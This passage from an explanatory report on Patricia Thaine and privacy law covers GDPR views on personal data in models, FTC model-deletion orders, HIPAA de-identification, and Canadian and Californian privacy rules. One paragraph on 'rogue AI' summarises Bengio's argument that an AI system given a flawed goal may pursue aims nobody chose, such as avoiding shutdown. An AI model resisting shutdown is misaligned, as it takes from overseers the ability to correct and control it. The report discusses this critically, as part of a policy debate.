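Regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. They should also consider what someone with direct access to the model could do, so an output filter alone may not make a model anonymous. According to the opinion, most claims of anonymity are likely to need a thorough evaluation. Nolte and colleagues read it as implying that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data, which goes further than the opinion does.

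The EDPB also disagreed with Hamburg about unlawful training. It said that if another company starts using a model that still contains personal data, regulators should consider whether that company properly checked how the developer obtained the data. The earlier violation stops mattering to the model's later use only if the developer has made the model anonymous.

Other German authorities have since moved toward the board's view. In July 2025, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. Pesch (2025), citing two independent sources, writes that at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's AI training, Hamburg's representatives explicitly gave up their earlier position.

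### What removal before training can do

If Ana's name and details never enter the training text, nobody has to find them in the parameters later. The company also has less reason to restrict who uses the model. The EDPB lists steps to limit the collection of personal data, or to make people less identifiable, as evidence a developer can offer that a model is anonymous. Even the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, who denied that models store personal data, recommended fine-tuning with as little of it as possible and preferring artificial data where suitable. Thaine and both sides of the legal dispute thus agree on limiting the personal data used in training.

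The benefit depends on the detector, because the training text still contains any identifier it misses and any combination of remaining details that identifies one person.

Removing personal data is also much harder for the general training that precedes fine-tuning. If a developer removed every name from the web text used in training, the model couldn't answer questions such as who wrote *Hamlet*. The developer would have to keep the names of public figures and remove those of private people, and software can't always distinguish the two.

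None of this fixes a model that has already been trained. Deleting Ana's file after training doesn't change the model's parameters, so the company still has to retrain the model, try unlearning or filter its answers. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on text without personal data still gets any personal data left in it by the original developer's training.

### Deletion orders as a motivator

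At MIT, Thaine argued that developers should build privacy in from the start and not add "a band-aid solution at the end". She also complained that a "massive patchwork of privacy regulations" made compliance difficult. She remarked that regulators disagree with one another, and an example soon followed. The Hamburg paper appeared less than two months later, and the EDPB contradicted it in December.

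Thaine thought fear of losing a model would make companies more careful. According to Rappler, she said "the motivator likely needed" was rising costs from data breaches, along with the US Federal Trade Commission forcing companies to delete models.

The FTC had done this to Everalbum, the developer of the photo app Ever. It alleged in January 2021 that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. In fact the company had switched it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and those users couldn't turn it off. It had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had built from its users' uploads. It had ninety days to destroy the models (Mintz,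 2024). The FTC had first ordered the deletion of algorithms in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users.

An order to delete a whole model avoids the problem of finding one person's data in it. It can also harm a company more than a fine if the model took months to train. Thaine's remedy would not have helped Everalbum, because the company had misled its users and nobody can train a face-recognition model on photos with the faces removed.

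The FTC has since become less willing to use this remedy. It often required companies to delete data and algorithms under Lina Khan, who led the agency until January 2025. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). The same day, the agency announced a settlement with OkCupid, a dating site that had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai for training face-recognition models. The settlement required no deletion, but Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, deleted three million photos and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The company confirmed to a Democratic member of Congress who had criticized the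 settlement that it had deleted the models.

Regulators elsewhere have adopted the remedy. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator (PIPC, 2025) ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored customers on whether they would have enough money for their purchases. Another company, Kakao Pay, had supplied the data without its users' consent. The threat Thaine described is therefore real, but it has weakened in the United States since her talk.

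### AI-specific law

Thaine expected AI-specific laws to add little on personal data. She said on The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast that data protection law already covered much of the subject, with two exceptions: bans on unacceptable uses, such as some public surveillance, and closer oversight of high-risk ones. The EU's AI Act, which became law later in 2024, mostly fits this prediction. It leaves the GDPR in force, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that the GDPR alone still governs memorized personal data. The Act's ban on building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos falls under her first exception.

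She was much more dismissive of regulation meant to prevent a "rogue AI", one that escapes human control and does catastrophic harm. In an article that the podcast's host quoted, she called the idea "so utterly absurd". She took no position on whether such a system was possible, but argued that if it was, a hostile state or a large criminal organization could build one and would not care about the rules. She compared this to computer viruses and fraud, which in her view legislation had done very little to stop. She argued that the only real defense would be to invest in AI that could counter the rogue system.

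Her argument depends on somebody building the dangerous system on purpose. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had described another route in his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, which the podcast's page lists as a resource. A developer with good intentions may give a capable system a goal that doesn't fully express what people want. The system may then pursue intermediate aims that nobody chose, such as avoiding shutdown, because they help with almost any goal. A law-abiding developer could cause such an accident, and rules on testing or system autonomy could make it less likely. Thaine may be right about criminals, but that is no reason to leave careful companies unregulated.

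## Health data and North American privacy law, 2024 to 2026

Removing names from a text often leaves enough information to recognize the people in it. Thaine made this point in Armilla AI's *People & AI*, a March 2024 interview with the head of the firm that assessed her company's software. She urged "a lot of caution" with the word anonymization because people often think it means removing names and Social Security numbers. They overlook quasi-identifiers such as religion, approximate location and political affiliation, which together make someone "exponentially" easier to recognize.

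"Exponentially" is close to literally true. If one person in ten shares each detail and the details are unrelated, three details together fit one person in a thousand and six fit one in a million. Real details such as religion and location overlap, so the number of candidates shrinks more slowly.

In the same interview she called personal information "toxic" and said that much of the value in unstructured data lies in the text around that information. This is true for a call center that wants to know whether its customers are angry, but less true in medicine, where a diagnosis may depend on a patient's age, recent travel and the dates of earlier treatment. She also said that removing details such as religion and origin reduces bias in a model's output, but gave no figures. Ancestry can also matter medically, for example when assessing the risk of sickle cell disease.

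### The company's turn to health care

Thaine was still chief executive in January 2025, when she gave an interview for TWIML AI's *Ensuring Privacy for Any LLM with Patricia Thaine* (2025). The episode summary lists the limits of anonymization and leaks from embeddings as topics. Embeddings are lists of numbers that software uses to compare texts by meaning. Thaine had told Armilla AI that someone can reverse an embedding and recover the personal information in the original text. A hospital that uses embeddings to make its notes searchable therefore has to protect the embeddings as well as the notes.

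On 15 August 2025 Private AI announced a new chief executive, Jonathan Niednagel, who had spent more than two decades building software businesses. The announcement, *Private AI Welcomes Jonathan Niednagel as CEO* (Graciano, 2025), described his task as making unstructured health data usable and did not mention Thaine.

By April 2026 Thaine chaired the company, which had been renamed Limina. According to HLTH's *How Limina Is Making Sensitive Health Data Safe for AI* (2026), a summary of an interview with her, the company kept getting requests because of its old name for language models that customers could run on their own premises, which it does not sell. Its customers included Providence Health, which used its software in training chatbots for patients and physicians.

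The HLTH summary also calls sending data to a cloud provider a "dealbreaker" for many health systems. US law allows a hospital to send patient data to a cloud company that signs a contract accepting HIPAA's duties, so hospitals that refuse are being more careful than the law requires.

### HIPAA's two routes

Once hospitals and insurers have de-identified patient data, HIPAA's privacy rule no longer applies to the data, so they can share them or train a model on them without the patients' permission. They can de-identify data in two ways:

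1. Under the "safe harbor" method, they remove 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and most details of dates and places. They must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.
2. Under "expert determination", a person with suitable statistical training finds that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis. The expert has to consider what the recipient could learn by combining the data with other information reasonably available to it.

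The first method is easier to check, but its list omits some identifying details, such as occupation. In its de-identification guidance, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives the example of a record that describes the patient as a former president of the state university. A hospital that noticed this would know the record could identify the patient, but a hospital that releases a million notes won't read them all, so it may never notice.

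An expert can account for such details, and detection software can help by counting how often they occur, but it can't make the legal finding. This fits the HLTH summary's point that a mature program needs statisticians and lawyers as well as engineers.

### Star signs

In her May 2024 talk in Massachusetts, Thaine gave zodiac signs as an example of something a simple detector would overlook. According to Rappler, she said that under HIPAA one must take care not to reveal the month of a birthday along with the year, so "zodiac signs are something you need to look out for".

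A note might describe a man born in 1961 as "a typical Scorpio". Scorpio runs from about October 23 to November 21, so the sign narrows his birth date from 365 possible days to about 30. Safe harbor lets a hospital keep the birth year of a patient under 90 but no other part of the date. The hospital can't keep the month even without the year, so the rule is slightly stricter than her remark suggests. Safe harbor's list of identifiers doesn't mention star signs, but HHS says that parts or derivatives of a listed identifier can't be kept either, and a star sign derives from the birthday.

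How much the man's star sign helps identify him depends on where he lives. Safe harbor allows the first three digits of a postal code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. An area just over that limit has about 10,000 men. If their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, 125 were born in 1961, and about ten of those are Scorpios. One more detail, such as a rare disease, could be enough to identify him. In an area of a million people, more than 500 men would share his birth year and sign.

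### The 0.04% target

According to HLTH, the goal is to keep the risk of re-identification below 0.04%, or 4 people in 10,000. HIPAA requires only that the risk be "very small", and according to HHS guidance, no single figure satisfies this standard in every case.

HLTH gives no source for its 0.04% target, but in that guidance HHS cites an estimate that about 0.04% of US residents have a unique combination of birth year, sex and first three postal digits. The target probably comes from there, because safe harbor leaves exactly these three details in the data. If so, the aim is to make a release no riskier than a safe-harbor table that holds only basic demographics.

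The estimate assumes an attacker who knows only those three facts about a person. According to the guidance, the combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit postal code is unique for more than half of US residents. A doctor's note may also mention a job, a divorce or a car crash that made the local news, and the 0.04% figure does not account for an attacker who can look those up.

In another respect, the figure overstates the danger, because a unique record still has no name on it. An attacker needs a second source that links the details to a name. In a test for the US government published in 2011, researchers tried to match about 15,000 de-identified patient records with commercial data. They correctly identified two people, or 0.013%.

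Health Canada and the European Medicines Agency use a risk threshold of 0.09 for clinical trial reports that companies publish. This means roughly that each patient must be indistinguishable from at least ten others, so an attacker who picks one of the eleven has a 9% chance of being right. The 0.04% figure measures something else, so a company that promises a risk below 0.04% should also say what it is measuring and what it assumes the attacker knows.

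### Re-identification with language models

Language models weaken the assumption that an attacker knows only a few facts, because they can pick out revealing details in a long text and search the web for matches. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, tested this in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists, without the participants' names. Li used widely available language models with web search on 24 of the scientists' interviews and linked six interviews to specific published work, which revealed the authors' names and in some cases pointed to a single person.

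Six of 24 is 25%, more than 600 times the 0.04% target. The comparison is unfair to hospitals because few patients publish their medical histories in the way scientists publish detailed accounts of their projects. Li's result is more relevant to patients whose cases have appeared in news reports, court records or their own posts.

In *Paradox of De-identification* (2026), Jiang and colleagues re-identified some patients from clinical notes stripped of safe-harbor identifiers, and a model could predict a patient's neighborhood from the diagnosis alone. Both studies support Thaine's warning about quasi-identifiers. But they also make her remedy harder to carry out, because the revealing detail may be the diagnosis itself, and a medical model trained on notes without diagnoses would be of little use.

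### California's deletion right

The California Consumer Privacy Act mostly leaves patient records to HIPAA, but it bans most attempts to re-identify patient data that a hospital has de-identified. For other personal information, it gives Californians a narrower right to deletion than European law does. The right covers only information that a business collected from them, such as what they typed into a chatbot, and not what the chatbot's developer bought from a data broker or scraped from someone else's blog. The business may also keep data it needs for certain purposes, such as completing an order or meeting a legal duty.

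The act's definition of personal information excludes "publicly available" information, including what people have themselves made available to the general public. Much of the web text that developers use for training therefore falls outside the act, whereas the GDPR has no such general exception.

Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are "capable of outputting personal information". This settles whether a model can contain personal information, a question that had divided European regulators. Under the bill, a company couldn't defend itself with the Hamburg commissioner's argument that a model holds only fragments of words. If a shop fine-tunes a model on its customers' chats and the model can repeat a customer's phone number, the model contains her personal information and her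 right to deletion applies to it. The bill doesn't specify whether the shop must remove the number by retraining, unlearning or filtering.

Thaine has said little in public about Californian law. The TWIML AI summary of her interview lists the CPRA, a 2020 ballot measure that amended the CCPA, among the topics but doesn't give her view of it. A company post, *The CCPA, CPRA, and California's Evolving Data Protection Landscape*, covers the subject at greater length.

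She has commented more on the number of different laws. In her 2024 talk she mentioned a bipartisan draft federal privacy bill that, in Rappler's summary, would ideally make compliance easier. The bill would have replaced many state privacy rules, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Canada's attempts at reform

Canada, Thaine's home country, has tried three times to replace PIPEDA, its federal privacy law for businesses. The first bill, introduced in 2020, failed. The second, Bill C-27, introduced in 2022, would have created a new privacy act (the CPPA), a tribunal and an act on artificial intelligence. It lapsed when the government ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, so the CPPA, which Thaine had cited at the PrivateGPT launch, never came into force.

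The government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. The law firm WeirFoulds notes in *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada’s Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* that the bill has no separate AI act. It would, however, require organizations to explain automated decisions that significantly affect people, and it would treat information they infer about a person as personal information. The largest administrative penalty would be 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

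The bill has moved slowly. In the summer, Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) showed it at second reading in the House of Commons, where it had not yet been debated. On 26 October, law professor Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, still listed privacy reform among the bills before Parliament. If the bill passes, it may not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

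PIPEDA covers "information about an identifiable individual" and defines neither de-identification nor anonymization, as Aird & Berlis' *Anonymization and De-Identification* explains. Both bills define the two terms, and they use "de-identify" for a weaker protection than HIPAA does:

| Law or bill | Term | Test | Does the law still cover the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | De-identified | 18 identifiers removed, or an expert finds a very small risk | No |
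| Ontario's health privacy law | De-identified | No reasonably foreseeable way to identify the person | No |
| C-27 and C-36 | De-identified | No direct identification, but some risk remains | Yes |
| C-27 | Anonymized | No identification by any means, following generally accepted best practices | No |
| C-36 | Anonymized | No reasonably foreseeable risk of identification in the circumstances | No |

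Both bills define "de-identify" the same way. Each requires safeguards that suit the purpose and the sensitivity of the data, and C-36 also requires organizations to consider the risk of identification when choosing them.

The bills differ more on anonymization. C-27 set an absolute standard that free text could hardly meet, since nobody can rule out every means of identifying a person from a long medical note. It also referred vaguely to "generally accepted best practices," and in 2023 the Privacy Commissioner asked Parliament to remove the phrase. C-36 drops it and replaces the absolute standard with one based on foreseeable risk. The new standard is closer to HIPAA's expert method, and customers of companies like Limina could realistically meet it. Studies like Li's may make it harder to meet over time, because a risk becomes foreseeable once researchers have demonstrated it.

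Both bills also require that anonymization be irreversible. A prompt filtered by PrivateGPT would not meet that requirement for the business that holds it, because the business keeps the key. A Canadian clinic that sent such a prompt to an American company would probably still need the privacy impact assessment that C-36 requires before personal information leaves the country.

Private AI's most detailed account of these definitions is *The Data Conundrum* (2023), a post by the privacy engineer Saima Fancy rather than Thaine. Fancy quoted C-27's definition of "de-identify" correctly but concluded that the proposed law would not regulate de-identified data and that organizations could generally use such data without notice or consent. Aird & Berlis point out that C-27 would still have covered the data and would have waived consent only for limited purposes, such as internal research. A hospital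 that relied on the post could have shared notes the law still protected. The mistake also supports Thaine's complaint about inconsistent rules, because Fancy's conclusion is correct for Ontario's health privacy law, which uses "de-identify" for a stricter standard.

### The Canadian investigation of ChatGPT

Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner announced an investigation of OpenAI on 4 April 2023, days after the Italian order. The privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined it. Their findings of 6 May 2026 concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began.

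According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the regulators accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose. But they found OpenAI had collected far too much personal information from the web, including health conditions, political views and details about children. They also found fault with how OpenAI handled requests to access, correct and delete personal information.

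OpenAI told them that linking training data to a particular person can be extremely difficult because the data are unstructured. Someone with a common name might learn only that the name appears somewhere in the data. This supports Thaine's founding argument that an organization can't disclose or delete data it can't find. OpenAI also said that removing a person's information from a trained model was not currently feasible. Instead, it blocks verified details from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training.

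During the investigation, OpenAI adopted the remedy Thaine recommends. It built a tool that detects and masks names, phone numbers and other personal information in web text and licensed data before training, and it now also uses the tool on users' chats. It had also retired both older models. The federal commissioner expected the tool to "significantly limit" the personal information in OpenAI's training data, and gave this as one reason for treating the complaint as conditionally resolved. The overview gives no figure for how much personal information the tool misses, and the regulators did not assess the newer models.

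OpenAI had already applied another company's filter to the user chats it used to fine-tune the older models. The regulators counted this in its favor when judging whether the collection was proportionate. But the federal, British Columbian and Albertan offices held that the filter couldn't ensure the removal of sensitive information, so OpenAI should have asked users for express consent.

British Columbia and Alberta considered the complaint unresolved even after the new measures. Their laws require consent for scraped personal data, and both provinces found that OpenAI had not obtained it and could not. Quebec also left the consent issue unresolved.

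Thaine told Armilla AI in 2024 that a company breaks the GDPR if it scrapes an EU citizen's address and trains a model on it without consent, though she added that she didn't think the courts had dealt with the question. Her view of consent misdescribes the GDPR but is much closer to Canadian law. In Canada, consent is the main basis for using personal information, and three regulators found that OpenAI lacked consent for scraped text.

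Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, also agreed with Thaine's central claim. He said in a news release from his office that "current privacy laws apply to AI", though he wanted Parliament to update them.

Bill C-36 would transfer enforcement from his office to a new commission. It would keep consent as the main rule but add an exception for legitimate interests, which an organization could use only after assessing and reducing the possible harm to people. privacylawyer.ca's *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026) notes that the bill does not expressly permit scraping the web to train AI. A developer might try to rely on the new exception, and could mask personal data before training as one way to show that it had reduced the harm.
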